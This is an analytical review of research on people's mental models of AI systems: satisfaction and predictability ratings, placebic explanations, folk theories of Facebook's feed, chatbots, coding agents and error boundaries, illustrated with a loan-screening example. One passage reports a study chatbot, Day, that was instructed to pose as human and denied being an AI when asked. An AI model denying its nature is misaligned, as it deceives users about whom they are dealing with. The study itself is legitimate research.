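Explanations raised the crowd workers' average rating by 0.42 points. By the end it had fallen by 1.11 points, well below its level before they saw any explanation. The moderated group's average fell by 0.87. Both groups had learned a little. On the eight test questions, the moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the crowd workers 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing.

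The crowd workers also spent less time on the explanations, an average of 3.8 minutes against 9.8 in the moderated group, yet they rated their understanding slightly higher at that point. Writing an account significantly lowered ratings only in the moderated group, whose members spent longer on it. Taking the test did not lower the average rating in either group. People seem to have made poor predictions without noticing, so taking a test before rating themselves may not make their ratings more realistic unless they also see their scores.

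The final drop has more than one possible explanation. Someone who has just learned that they got three out of eight questions right might lower their rating out of disappointment, whatever they believe about the model. The results page also showed the model's predictions for the test cases, with explanations, so some participants may have rated themselves lowest when they understood the model best. No one took the test before seeing explanations, so the study can't show how much of the initial rise of 0.42 came from real learning.

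### Comparing ratings with predictions

Schuff and colleagues compared perceived and tested understanding more directly. They had 200 crowd workers learn how a program labelled restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The program added up scores for individual words and handled negation badly, so it labelled "Wasn't good..." as positive. Participants studied 20 examples, predicted the labels of new sentences, and then filled in the predictability scale.

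The correlation between people's ratings and the number of labels they predicted correctly was 0.05. With 200 people, the true figure could plausibly lie between about −0.09 and 0.19, and even 0.19 would be a weak correlation. The average rating was 5.39 out of 7, so most participants felt fairly sure they could predict the program.

Different things also affected the ratings and the predictions. Participants who saw how much each word mattered as a heatmap felt better able to predict the program than those who saw it as a bar chart, but they did not predict it any better. Two other groups saw no explanations and used versions of the program with random noise added to the word scores. They predicted the program less well than people who used it without noise, but their ratings were not significantly lower. If the bank's officers behaved the same way, new colours on the screen could raise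 their ratings, and an update that made the system erratic might go unnoticed.

With the coloured shapes, by contrast, people's ratings did reflect how predictable the system was. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people have their own opinions about whether a review is positive, and that this familiarity makes the program seem easier to predict than it is. People have no such opinions about whether an orange triangle belongs in class A. Loan officers are more like the readers of reviews, because they have their own views on who should get a loan.

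Schuff and colleagues nevertheless report that perceived predictability does predict correctness. Their statistical model also accounts for trust, the time people spent and several other factors, and it allows for curved relationships. In that model, people who rated the program as more predictable made somewhat more correct predictions (p = 0.01), while people who trusted it more made fewer. Trust and perceived predictability are positively correlated (0.56), so trust may partly hide a real link between feeling able to predict the program and being able to. This is worth testing again, but for now a researcher who has only the officers' predictability scores can infer very little about how well they would do on a test.

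Earlier work found a similar gap. According to Schuff and colleagues, Hase and Bansal had people rate whether an explanation showed them why a system "thought what it did", and found that these ratings did not predict how accurately people anticipated the system's outputs. Buçinca and colleagues found that trust ratings did not predict this accuracy either. Hong and Roth's participants became much more confident after reading GPT-4's explanations, but hardly more accurate.

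### Explanations that carry no information

If satisfaction ratings measured what an explanation teaches, people should give low ratings to one that teaches nothing. Researchers test this with explanations that contain no useful information, called placebic explanations. A placebic explanation of a bank's decision might read, "The system rejected this application after considering the applicant's financial details." In a small study by Eiband and colleagues, placebic explanations in a nutrition app raised people's trust about as much as real ones did.

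Two experiments have compared placebic explanations with "actionable" ones, which give people new information they can use in other cases. In the first, reported in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), crowd workers solved chess puzzles. During practice, an AI agent recommended a move whenever they chose a wrong one. One group got only the recommendation. A second got the recommendation with a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got the recommendation with an actionable explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved test puzzles without help.

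In the second experiment in *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the ages at which fictional people should start claiming US Social Security pensions to receive the most money over their lives. After each practice case, everyone saw the best ages according to an online calculator. The placebic group might also read that claiming at 70 would pay the most in the long run, which they already knew from the answer. The actionable group might read that someone with a long life ahead should claim later because this makes the monthly payments larger.

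| Average test result | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess score (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Pension error in years (lower is better) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

In both experiments, people who read actionable explanations did significantly better than people who read placebic ones. In the chess experiment, the actionable group did not differ significantly from people who had no explanation. In the pension experiment, it earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than the group with no explanation, but its average error was not significantly lower (p = 0.073). The chess result is also less reliable because the analysis left out 163 of 371 attempts at test puzzles, including unfinished ones, and so discarded some evidence of who had failed to learn.

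Satisfaction did not reflect these differences. Satisfaction with the practice section and with the agent was about the same in all three groups of chess players. In the pension experiment, the placebic and actionable groups' ratings of the agent were equivalent to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Neither experiment found that placebic explanations made people significantly more satisfied with their practice than no explanation did, although the chess paper presents that effect as one of its main claims.

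The wording of the items explains some of this. Two of the three statements used to measure satisfaction with the agent in the pension experiment were about enjoyment, including "I enjoyed the AI agent." There is little reason to expect a useful remark about life expectancy to make the exercise more enjoyable. Three other statements, which Shymanski and colleagues grouped as "explanatory power", came closer to measuring perceived understanding, including one that the explanations helped people understand the scenarios better. The actionable group rated these somewhat higher than the placebic group did. The difference was not significant (p = 0.091), but the ratings were not close enough to count as equivalent either. The experiment therefore shows that enjoyment is a poor test of an explanation, but leaves open whether people can tell a useful explanation from an empty one when asked directly.

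Ratings were also more strongly linked to performance in the pension experiment than in Schuff and colleagues' study. The figures below are correlations with accuracy, so a positive number means people who gave higher ratings tended to make smaller errors.

| Rating in the pension experiment | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the practice section | 0.39 |
| Explanatory power | 0.32 |
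| Satisfaction with the agent | 0.07 |

The first two correlations are large enough to matter, but participants filled in the questionnaire after a test that showed them the right answer and their bonus after every case. They already knew how well they had done, and someone who had just earned most of the available money would naturally agree that the practice section had prepared them well. To find out whether people can judge their own understanding, researchers have to collect the ratings before giving any feedback.

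The tests in both experiments measured skill at the task as well as knowledge of the AI agent. An accountant who advises on pensions could have matched the calculator without reading any explanations.

### What a rating can support

Questionnaires do have practical advantages. Hoffman and colleagues' scale takes a minute or two to fill in and is scored by adding up eight numbers. The same items work for different systems, so a bank could compare ratings of its screening system with ratings of its chatbot. A prediction test wouldn't allow this, because questions about loan decisions can't test what people know about a chatbot. The comparison would still need care, since people may judge a familiar subject more generously.

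Perceived understanding also matters in its own right, because people who feel lost may stop using a system that would help them. Schuff and colleagues cite a study of teaching by Deslauriers and colleagues in which students learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt that they had learned less. The extra effort seems to have made the active classes feel less successful, which could put students off a method that works. Something similar could happen at the bank if a new kind of explanation made officers work through difficult cases, and they learned about the payslip problem but came away less sure of themselves. If the bank only tested the officers, it would count this as a success and could miss the risk, which a questionnaire would reveal, that they might ask for the old explanations back.

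If the bank redesigns its explanations, randomly assigns officers to the old or new version, and finds that the new one is rated a point higher on average, it can conclude that the redesign made officers feel better informed. That is a reasonable goal, and a validated questionnaire is the right way to measure it. But the higher ratings don't show that officers now know which income figure the system uses, because a more attractive display could have produced the same rise.

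Ratings are more informative when the bank also tests the same officers. Paul would probably rate his understanding highly and then fail every question about seasonal workers, so he is unlikely to look for the gap in his understanding on his own. A colleague who answers those questions correctly but rates her understanding low may benefit more from seeing her test scores than from more explanations.

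## Studies of people using AI systems in daily life

Ines came to believe in the 3,000 limit over years of work, without anyone teaching it to her. A single-session experiment can't show how a belief like that develops. In a field study, researchers follow people who use a system for their own purposes, usually without instruction, and who can ignore it when they are busy. The researchers can see which beliefs people form on their own, whether they still hold them weeks later, and what they do when the system contradicts those beliefs. But they have much less control than in an experiment, because every participant sees different cases and the system often belongs to a company that doesn't disclose how it works.

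### Six weeks with a door display

One early field study avoided the second problem because the researchers built the system themselves. In *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) studied a system that predicted whether a manager could be interrupted, over six weeks in a university's human resources department. Screens outside four managers' offices showed a colour between green (free) and red (busy). The researchers interviewed eight people who reported to those managers. None of the eight knew anything about programming or machine learning.

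For three months, the system had prompted each manager once an hour to report how interruptible they were, and had learned to predict the answers from signals such as typing, open windows on the computer and sound in the room. Tullio and colleagues then switched off the learning so they could compare people's beliefs with a system that stayed the same. The screens in one building showed only the current colour, while those in the other also listed up to three signals that had contributed most to it, such as "talking detected".

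Each participant gave five interviews, one before the screens went up and four afterwards, about a week apart. They said what information they thought the system used, how important each piece was, and how the system turned it into a colour. They then tried to use these ideas to explain their recent experiences with the screens.

As the weeks passed, participants named significantly fewer signals that they thought the system used, and a larger share of those they named were correct. The average number of correct signals barely changed, from 2.1 in the first week to 2.0 in the last, so their lists improved because they dropped wrong ideas, not because they learned new facts. Some dropped ideas for poor reasons. One participant ruled out cameras as "too Big Brother", which happened to be right. Another ruled out sound because the colour hadn't changed after she talked with her manager in the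 office. Her test was sensible, but the system did use sound.

Participants' beliefs about how the system worked hardly changed. They described four kinds of process, and they gave much the same description in every interview.

| How participants thought the system chose a colour | Participants |
|---|---|
| It compares current activity with the manager's usual level | 3 |
| It works through a simple set of yes-or-no rules | 2 |
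| It recognises what the manager is doing and looks up how important that is | 2 |
| The manager sets the colour by hand | 1 |

The first description was the closest to the real system. The participant who held the last one kept to it throughout the study. When the interviewer asked why the screen might be red while the manager was free, the participant suggested that the manager had finished her work but hadn't yet pressed the key. This participant's screen also listed the signals behind each colour. The list was accurate, but the participant took the signals for the manager's reasons for choosing the colour, so it supported the false belief that she had set it.

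Listing the signals made no significant difference to how many signals people got right, but with only four people in each building, the study could have missed even a large effect. When participants learned about a new signal from the screen one week, they almost never mentioned it the next, unless the signal was sound. Like Norman's calculator users, they forgot details that they would probably have got right if tested on the day they learned them.

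Tullio and colleagues take the steady descriptions as a sign that the interviews were reliable, since participants had to describe the whole system each time. But people who have explained a theory to a researcher may also want to sound consistent the following week. Participants rarely discussed the system with one another, in some cases because they thought it would be cheating, whereas colleagues outside a study might well discuss it. Participants may also have had little reason to correct their theories. They and two colleagues outside the study filled in 43 short questionnaires at the office doors, and they reported in only nine of them that they had relied on the screen to decide whether to interrupt.

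### Folk theories of the News Feed

Researchers who study social media call beliefs like these "folk theories", meaning users' informal explanations of how an algorithm works. A folk theory is part of a user's mental model, but researchers who collect folk theories tend to have a different aim from those who score mental models. According to *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), folk theory researchers care more about what a theory implies about users' perceptions than about whether it is correct.

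Much of this work began with Facebook's News Feed, which selects and orders posts from a user's friends and the pages they follow. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users from the area around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to roughly match the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. The researchers asked them whether an imagined public post by a friend would appear in their feed. Twenty-five (62.5 per cent) did not know that Facebook left anything out. When they missed a post, they assumed they had scrolled too fast or hadn't visited often enough. The study ran in 2013, according to Social Science Space, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people know about the filtering now.

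Not knowing about the filter led some people to false beliefs about their friends. Seven participants had assumed that friends whose posts never appeared didn't post. Others had concluded that a friend had chosen not to share things with them because the two of them weren't close.

The other 15 participants had mostly worked out for themselves that Facebook filtered their feeds. Twelve had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others, and seven had reasoned that with so much material on the site, something had to filter it. The 15 visited Facebook an average of 27 times a day, compared with 7 for the rest, and were more likely to post and to adjust their settings. How long they had been on the site made no noticeable difference. Eslami and colleagues conclude that people need to engage actively with an algorithm, not just see its output, to discover it without help. But knowing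 about the filter could also lead to some of this activity, since it gives people more reason to change their settings. The evidence that activity leads to discovery is stronger for the seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group. All seven knew about the filter, and Facebook shows such managers how many people each post has reached, which is a strong clue that it exists.

The researchers then showed every participant FeedVis, a tool they had built that displayed all of the participant's friends' recent posts beside the ones that had appeared in the participant's feed. The comparison showed whether Facebook filtered posts, so the researchers could mark beliefs about filtering as right or wrong, but it didn't show why Facebook hid a particular post. Facebook was using close to 100,000 factors at the time, and people outside the company knew little about how it combined them. One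 participant thought that a picture posted without a comment was less likely to reach friends' feeds. She may have been right, but without a reference account the researchers could only record what she believed and did.

Eslami and colleagues left these theories for later work. *First I "like" it, then I hide it* describes ten of them, drawn from interviews with 40 Facebook users before, during and after they saw alternative displays of their feed. In *Understanding User Beliefs About Algorithmic Curation in the Facebook News Feed*, Rader and Gray (2015) instead surveyed people about whether they thought their feed showed every post by their friends, and analysed the written answers. They too found a wide range of beliefs and causal explanations. Interviews and surveys like these are good at revealing theories that a researcher would never have thought to list, but they can't show which are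 true.

People act on folk theories whether or not the theories are true. Eslami and colleagues cite teenagers who added product names to their posts because they believed Facebook ranked posts with commercial words higher. They also cite users who blocked new mothers for posting too many baby pictures, although the pictures were common in the feed because other users liked them. Rader and Gray point out that the algorithm also takes users' behaviour as input, so users' beliefs may change what the system does.

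Acting on a belief can also hide the evidence against it. If Ines tells people who earn less than 3,000 not to bother applying, she will never see the system pass someone like applicant B. She would still see it reject an occasional high earner, such as applicant C, but she could attribute that to something unusual about the case, as the office worker did with the red screen.

Two to six months later, Eslami and colleagues emailed their 40 participants, and 30 replied. Twenty-one said they had started trying to influence what they saw, for example by switching to the most recent posts or being more careful about what they "liked". One had stopped using Facebook because she felt it had lied to her. The researchers asked about satisfaction and habits, not about how participants now thought the algorithm worked, so the replies don't show whether participants' theories had become more accurate.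 They also asked what participants had changed as a result of the study, but some would probably have changed their settings anyway, and there was no group without FeedVis to show how many.

### What chatbots remember and want

Chatbot users form theories about things that Facebook users had no reason to consider, such as what the system remembers about them and whether it has intentions. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) looks at beliefs about memory in chatbots that can store information about a user and retrieve it later. Some participants thought the memory lasted only for a single conversation. Others saw it as an extension of the training data or as an active way of processing information, and many admitted they didn't know how it worked. When the chatbot got stuck, people who held the first belief would open a new chat to clear its memory,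 which may not work if the chatbot carries stored information into new chats.

Users' beliefs about what a chatbot remembers are easier to check than their theories about the News Feed. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) describes a way to compare the memories ChatGPT has stored with what users said to it. A researcher could also ask people what they think the chatbot has saved about them and score their answers against the stored entries. The entries would show what the chatbot stores, but not how it uses that information in an answer.

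Intentions are harder to study with a commercial chatbot, because the provider may give it instructions that neither the user nor the researcher can see. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, avoided this problem by building their own chatbot, Day. Twenty-two adults chatted with it for about a month, averaging nearly nine sessions and 3.4 hours of conversation. Day followed one of two hidden strategies. It either kept asking about the same subject in more depth, even when the person tried to change it, or got "bored" and jumped to new topics. Day was also instructed to present itself as a human, and it denied being an AI when one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza.

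Participants noticed both patterns, describing Day as "pushy" when it followed the first strategy and as spontaneous, with "a mind of its own", when it followed the second. These descriptions of its behaviour were quite accurate, but the boredom came from a line in Day's instructions. In interviews at the end of the month, the researchers gradually revealed those instructions and the profile Day had built of each person. Some participants felt empowered, while others were disenchanted, as if they had seen the strings on a puppet.

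Yun and colleagues studied who people felt was in control of the conversation, so they did not set out to score participants' guesses about the strategies. They could have scored the guesses against the instructions, which they had written, but this reference account would have been incomplete because commercial language models wrote Day's messages and determined how the instructions were carried out.

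People may often describe a chatbot's behaviour correctly but be wrong about its cause. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) argues that people can notice that a companion chatbot adapts to them but misunderstand how, and so conclude that it has come to care about them. People can also explain the same failure in different ways. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro in which users with a computing background, or a lot of practice, treated a nonsensical reply as an error and carried on. Novices thought the chatbot was acting on its own, and found this unsettling. Both groups could tell that something had gone wrong, so asking whether the reply was correct would not have revealed how their explanations differed.

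### What coding agents are doing

An AI agent can act as well as answer, which makes false beliefs about it more harmful. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied software practitioners who use coding agents such as Claude Code. These agents edit files and run commands on the user's computer, and often ask for permission first. The researchers interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then used the answers to write a survey that 115 others completed.

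In the survey, 73.0 per cent said they fully understood how their agents behaved, and only 0.9 per cent said they didn't understand it at all. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. They felt confident about changes and outputs they could see, but less sure how an agent decided what to do or when to ask for permission. The two samples may have differed in other ways, but the interviews could also have made people more modest, because people who have to explain how something works may discover that they can't, as in the experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth.

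The survey also found that 62.6 per cent had doubts about whether agents were doing what they said. Since 73.0 per cent claimed full understanding, at least 41 of the 115 respondents must have given both answers. The two answers can be consistent, because someone who understands agents well may have learned not to assume that their reports are accurate.

About 74 per cent of respondents reviewed the agent's changes themselves, and 67 per cent looked at its logs or written reasoning. The changes are good evidence of what an agent did, but the reasoning may be less useful, because Levy and colleagues found that people were poor at telling which steps in such texts depended on which others.

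Approvals of permission requests are a poor measure of what users believe, because many don't reflect any particular expectation. One interviewee did approve an action expecting one thing, and the agent did another. But of the 107 respondents who answered the questions on permissions, only 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, while 20.6 per cent said they approved by default and 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues cite a report that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of requests. A rate that high could come from users who understand that nearly all requests are harmless or from users who have stopped reading. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to interrupt some requests, ask users what the command was going to do, and compare their answers with the log.

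### When the system changes

Tullio and colleagues froze their system to make users' beliefs easier to score. Companies rarely freeze theirs, and an update can make a correct belief false. Studies that interview the same users before and after a chatbot update are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from public posts. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) examined Reddit reactions to three OpenAI models. Many users saw GPT-5 as a forced replacement for a system they had built into their work and emotional lives, and the release of GPT-5.1 calmed some of the anger without producing much enthusiasm. Such posts are evidence that people noticed a change and disliked it, but not of what they thought had changed or whether they were right, and users who noticed nothing had no reason to post.

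Users who aren't told about an update may keep treating the system as they did before. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier research in which people struggled to adjust their trust after an update unless the researchers made the differences obvious.

People's beliefs about a system can also change just from spending more time with it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots over several sessions, participants in every condition came to see the chatbot as more competent and more useful, and felt closer to it. Without conditions to compare, the researchers could easily have attributed these changes to personalisation. Most studies of chatbots and agents in everyday use have no such comparison, so when users say their understanding has grown, it is hard to know why.

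Suppose the bank's developers fix the payslip problem by having the screening system use average income over the year. Ines's belief about seasonal workers, the most useful thing she knew, is now out of date, and she wastes time checking sound rejections. Paul, who always assumed the rejections were sound, is now right about seasonal workers without having learned anything.

The bank could test whether officers notice the change by making it at a random half of its branches a month before the rest. It would interview officers at all the branches just before the first change and again at the end of that month. Some officers might stop mentioning seasonal workers because they were tired of the question, but that should happen equally often in both groups. If officers at the updated branches still warned about seasonal workers as often as the others did, the update probably had not changed their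 mental models.

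## Whether better mental models lead to better decisions

The bank could object that it doesn't need to know what its officers believe. It bought the screening system to improve lending decisions, and it can measure those by giving officers past applications and checking their answers. How well they decide matters far more to the bank than whether their beliefs, such as Ines's belief in a 3,000 limit, are correct. People ran Berry and Broadbent's simulated plant well without understanding it properly, which supports this view.

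The objection rests partly on the claim that people's beliefs about a system have little effect on how well they decide. Experiments can test this claim, and Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize the opposite, that a good mental model leads to better performance. The objection also assumes that scores on past cases will carry over to future ones. Even if the officers' scores are good today, their beliefs may be the bank's only warning that the scores are about to fall.

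### Teaching people how a recommender works

For *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues built an internet radio service called AuPair and had 62 people use it for five days. Only one participant knew any computer science. Users started a station by naming an artist, then tried to make it fit their taste by rating songs, asking for something more energetic, or telling AuPair to prefer or avoid descriptions such as "garage rock".

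Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. A randomly chosen 30 people had another 15 minutes on how AuPair worked, including how it used the words that describe artists to decide which artists were similar. On the first and last days, all participants answered six multiple-choice questions about which action would best achieve a goal, such as getting more music by artists like the Beatles. They also said how many of the four options they could rule out. The researchers scored the answers as

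score = sum of (correctness × confidence)

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and confidence runs from 1 to 4. Someone who was completely sure and always wrong would score −24, and someone who was completely sure and always right would score 24.

People who had the extra tutorial scored significantly higher on both days (p = 0.004 and p < 0.001). People learned much less from using the service, as neither group's average score changed significantly over the five days. The group without the extra tutorial still became more confident in their own explanation of AuPair, with average confidence rising from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, close to the other group's 5.3.

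The tutorial improved people's knowledge, but it didn't make them significantly more satisfied with their playlists (p = 0.129). Final scores did not predict satisfaction either (p = 0.272). The change in a person's score from the first day to the last was more closely related to their outcomes.

| Outcome | How it related to an improved score | p |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling that adjusting AuPair was worth the effort | Higher, though the change explained only 7% of the variation | 0.041 |
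| Satisfaction with the playlists | Higher, explaining 6% of the variation | 0.053 |
| Time spent using AuPair | Lower (correlation −0.27) | 0.032 |
| Number of adjustments and checks, with extra tutorial | Higher (correlation 0.39) | 0.031 |
| Number of adjustments and checks, without it | No relation (correlation 0.01) | 0.952 |

Kulesza and colleagues conclude that people whose mental models improved most got better at adjusting the service. That is possible, but improvement here means a change in score, so a person who scored 20 on both days counts as not having improved, while one who rose from −5 to 5 does count. If accurate beliefs helped people adjust the service, the first person should have had better playlists than the second, and final scores should have predicted satisfaction.

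People may also have learned more about AuPair because they were getting on well with it. The researchers argue against this because greater use of the controls was correlated with greater learning only in the group that had the extra tutorial. But with about 30 people in each group, the correlations of 0.39 and 0.01 could easily differ by chance. The firmest evidence comes from comparing the randomly assigned groups, which shows a clear effect on knowledge but no clear effect on results.

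### Learning where an AI goes wrong

The extra tutorial was mostly about how AuPair worked. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) instead studied knowledge of an AI's error boundary, using a game in which crowd workers inspected objects on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each object defective. Players could accept the recommendation or press a button to compute the right answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by computing.

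The researchers chose the rule for defects at random, so players could not judge objects themselves. They could earn money only by learning when to trust Marvin. On average, their earnings got closer to the maximum as the game went on.

One player's log shows how she learned when to overrule Marvin, which was wrong about every small circle. After an early loss, she learned to overrule it on small red circles, but she kept accepting its answers on small blue ones and losing money. She eventually learned to overrule those too, then mistakenly accepted its answer on another red one. It took her about 45 rounds to treat all small circles alike.

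Players did worse when Marvin's errors were harder to describe. They earned less when it failed on two kinds of object, such as red squares and small circles, than when it failed on one. They also tended to earn less when each object had more visible features, because there were more patterns to consider.

Randomness also made learning harder. In some versions, Marvin was wrong about only 85 or 70 per cent of one group of objects and right about everything else. Players still improved with time, but were slower to trust it where it was right. In another version, it was wrong about 85 per cent of one group and 15 per cent of everything else, and the share of players choosing the best action stayed close to half.

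The payoffs may partly explain that last result. When Marvin never erred outside the failing group, accepting its answer there was worth 4 cents. When it erred in 15 per cent of those cases, accepting was worth only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). In that case, players who computed every answer themselves gave up very little, so they had less reason to work out the pattern.

The researchers hired 25 workers for each version and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude careless ones. This probably also excluded some people who tried to learn but failed, and so made learning look easier than it was.

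*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites this work as showing that the accuracy of people's mental models predicts how well they perform with an AI. Accuracy did predict performance in the game, but players had no other way to do well. A loan officer can sometimes spot a bad rejection from what she knows about lending, without any beliefs about the system. She also gets worse feedback than Marvin's players, who learned the right answer after every round. The bank never finds out whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid.

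### What the error boundary is worth

The game's payoffs can show when it helps an officer more to know the system's errors than to know how it works. Suppose that accepting a right output earns the bank 4 points, accepting a wrong one costs it 16, and checking an application by hand comes to 0 after paying for the officer's time. If e is the chance that an output is wrong, accepting it is worth

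4 × (1 − e) − 16 × e

on average. This is positive only if e is below 20 per cent.

As before, the system is wrong about 15 of 100 applications, including ten seasonal workers it should have passed. An officer who knows only the overall error rate should accept every output, which earns 85 × 4 − 15 × 16, or 100 points. Suppose 12 of the 100 applicants are seasonal workers. The system is then wrong about 83 per cent of them and about 6 per cent of everyone else. Ines checks those 12 by hand and accepts the other 88 outputs, of which 83 are right. She earns 83 × 4 − 5 × 16, or 252 points.

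Paul accepts every output and earns 100, although he can predict outputs better than she can. That ability doesn't help him in this task, because the output is already on his screen and he needs to know whether it is right.

Ines's advantage depends on the errors being concentrated in a group she can recognise. If the system's 15 errors were spread evenly across all kinds of applicant, every output would have a 15 per cent chance of being wrong and would be worth accepting. Ines would then score about 12 points lower than Paul because she checks the seasonal workers.

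People who understand a system better can be worse at catching its mistakes. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote a cover letter with an AI assistant that occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. Participants who had read how the assistant worked understood it better and judged it more usable than those who had read only what it did, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. Knowing how the assistant worked may have made them less watchful, or they may have focused on the system instead of the letter. Participants in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study likewise corrected a badly wrong estimate of a flat's price less when they could see the model's formula.

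Developers can also teach people the error boundary directly. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers measure how an AI performs on different groups of cases and give users short descriptions of the results. The bank might tell officers that the system wrongly rejects most seasonal workers. Paul could then earn 252 points as well, without learning anything about payslips. This only works for errors that the developers have found.

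### When predictions and decisions disagree

If being able to predict a system's output doesn't always improve people's decisions, a prediction test may be a poor way to choose which explanation to show them. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. They used a simulated AI that judged whether a meal's fat content was above a certain percentage and was correct for three quarters of the meals.

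The study compared two kinds of explanation. One showed four pictures of meals that the AI considered similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation, and used the explanation to predict the AI's decision. In another, 102 people judged the fat content for themselves. Of these, 65 had the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 had recommendations alone, and 18 had no help.

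| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the prediction experiment (out of 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust in the decision experiment (out of 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |

People predicted the AI's decisions equally well with either explanation, but those who saw similar meals were much better at rejecting its mistakes (p = 0.01). People gave higher trust ratings to the similar meals in the prediction experiment, but to the ingredients in the decision experiment. A designer relying on the ratings from the decision experiment would therefore have chosen the explanation that let more errors through. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

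Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from attention. To predict the AI, people have to study the explanation. When they make their own decisions, they can ignore it and accept the recommendation, and they may be more inclined to do so if the explanation takes effort. Consistent with this, when 11 people in a follow-up made the same decisions while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, as most people in the prediction experiment had. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention than they otherwise would, so findings from think-aloud interviews should also be treated with caution.

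The results are evidence against using prediction scores alone, but they don't show that beliefs are irrelevant. The prediction experiment gave people the true fat content, so it never tested whether they could tell when the AI was likely to be wrong. The pictures may also have helped partly in ways that didn't depend on a lasting mental model. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Anyone who looked at the four pictures could see that something was wrong and reject the answer without learning how the AI would handle the next meal.

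Three recommendations were right for every wrong one, so the rates in the table come to about 74 per cent overall accuracy for similar meals and 73 per cent for ingredients. A researcher who looked only at overall accuracy, or only at predictions, would have missed the difference in error detection. People with explanations did better than people with recommendations alone (74 against 68 per cent), but they would have scored 75 per cent by accepting every recommendation.

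### Testing the step in between

To show that explanations improve decisions by improving mental models, a study has to record who saw explanations, test how well each person understands the system, and measure how good their decisions are. Researchers call this testing for a mediator, which here is understanding. If understanding is the mediator, people who see explanations should understand the system better, and most of their advantage in decisions should disappear when researchers compare them with people who understand it equally well without explanations.

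Recent experiments on decisions give some reason to doubt that explanations usually work this way. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how often people relied on an AI appropriately, by following right advice and overriding wrong advice. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI combined its advice into a single recommendation, and by 3.8 when it gave the parts separately. But people overrode 40.0 per cent of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.515). People should have overridden more wrong advice if the explanations had taught them where the AI fails. More likely, the explanations made people readier to follow advice in general, which helps when most of it is right.

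In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered hard questions in three stages. They got 37.0 per cent right on their own, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation. The explanations made no difference to accuracy, although people's confidence rose over the stages. Participants knew the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time, so many would have done better to follow it more often.

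Neither result shows what people believed about the AI. If explanations fail to improve decisions, people may not have understood them, or may have understood them but learned nothing about the AI's errors. A designer would need to know which, because clearer wording could solve only the first problem.

A mediation analysis would help, but officers who learn more from an explanation may also be more careful, and careful officers would probably make better decisions anyway. To rule out carefulness as the cause, the bank could teach a randomly chosen half of its officers about seasonal workers, confirm with a test that they learned it, and compare the two groups' decisions on new applications.

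### Where knowing the mechanism pays

In the payoff calculation, Ines earned more than Paul because the bank's applicants stayed the same. Suppose Paul now learns that the system takes income from the latest payslip, and both officers move to a branch with no seasonal workers. Twenty of the 100 applicants there have just received a yearly bonus. The system treats the bonus month as typical and wrongly passes eight of them. It is also wrong about five of the other 80.

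Ines knows only about seasonal workers, so she sees nothing to check. She accepts everything and earns 87 × 4 − 13 × 16 = 140 points. Paul can work out that a bonus will make the system err just as a bad month does, so he checks the 20 applications by hand and earns 75 × 4 − 5 × 16 = 220. Ines could learn about bonuses from experience, but only after seeing bad loans.

Contesting a decision also requires some knowledge of the mechanism. Ines can tell applicant E, the seasonal worker, that the rejection is probably a mistake. Paul can now tell E that the system used an income of 2,000 when E averages 5,000 over the year, and E can cite this error in an appeal. Ines would also give applicant A poor advice, because she thinks A needs to earn 3,000 a month, when reducing debt payments to 800 would be enough.

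The same goes for debugging. Developers can use Ines's warning about seasonal workers to choose which cases to examine, and the payslip to work out what to change. AuPair's users faced a similar problem when a station played the wrong songs. Knowing how the service judged similarity could help them see that a specific word such as "Merseybeat" would steer it better than a broad one such as "oldies". Kulesza and colleagues' results are only weak evidence that this knowledge led to better playlists, but it is hard to see how someone could choose the right control without any of it.

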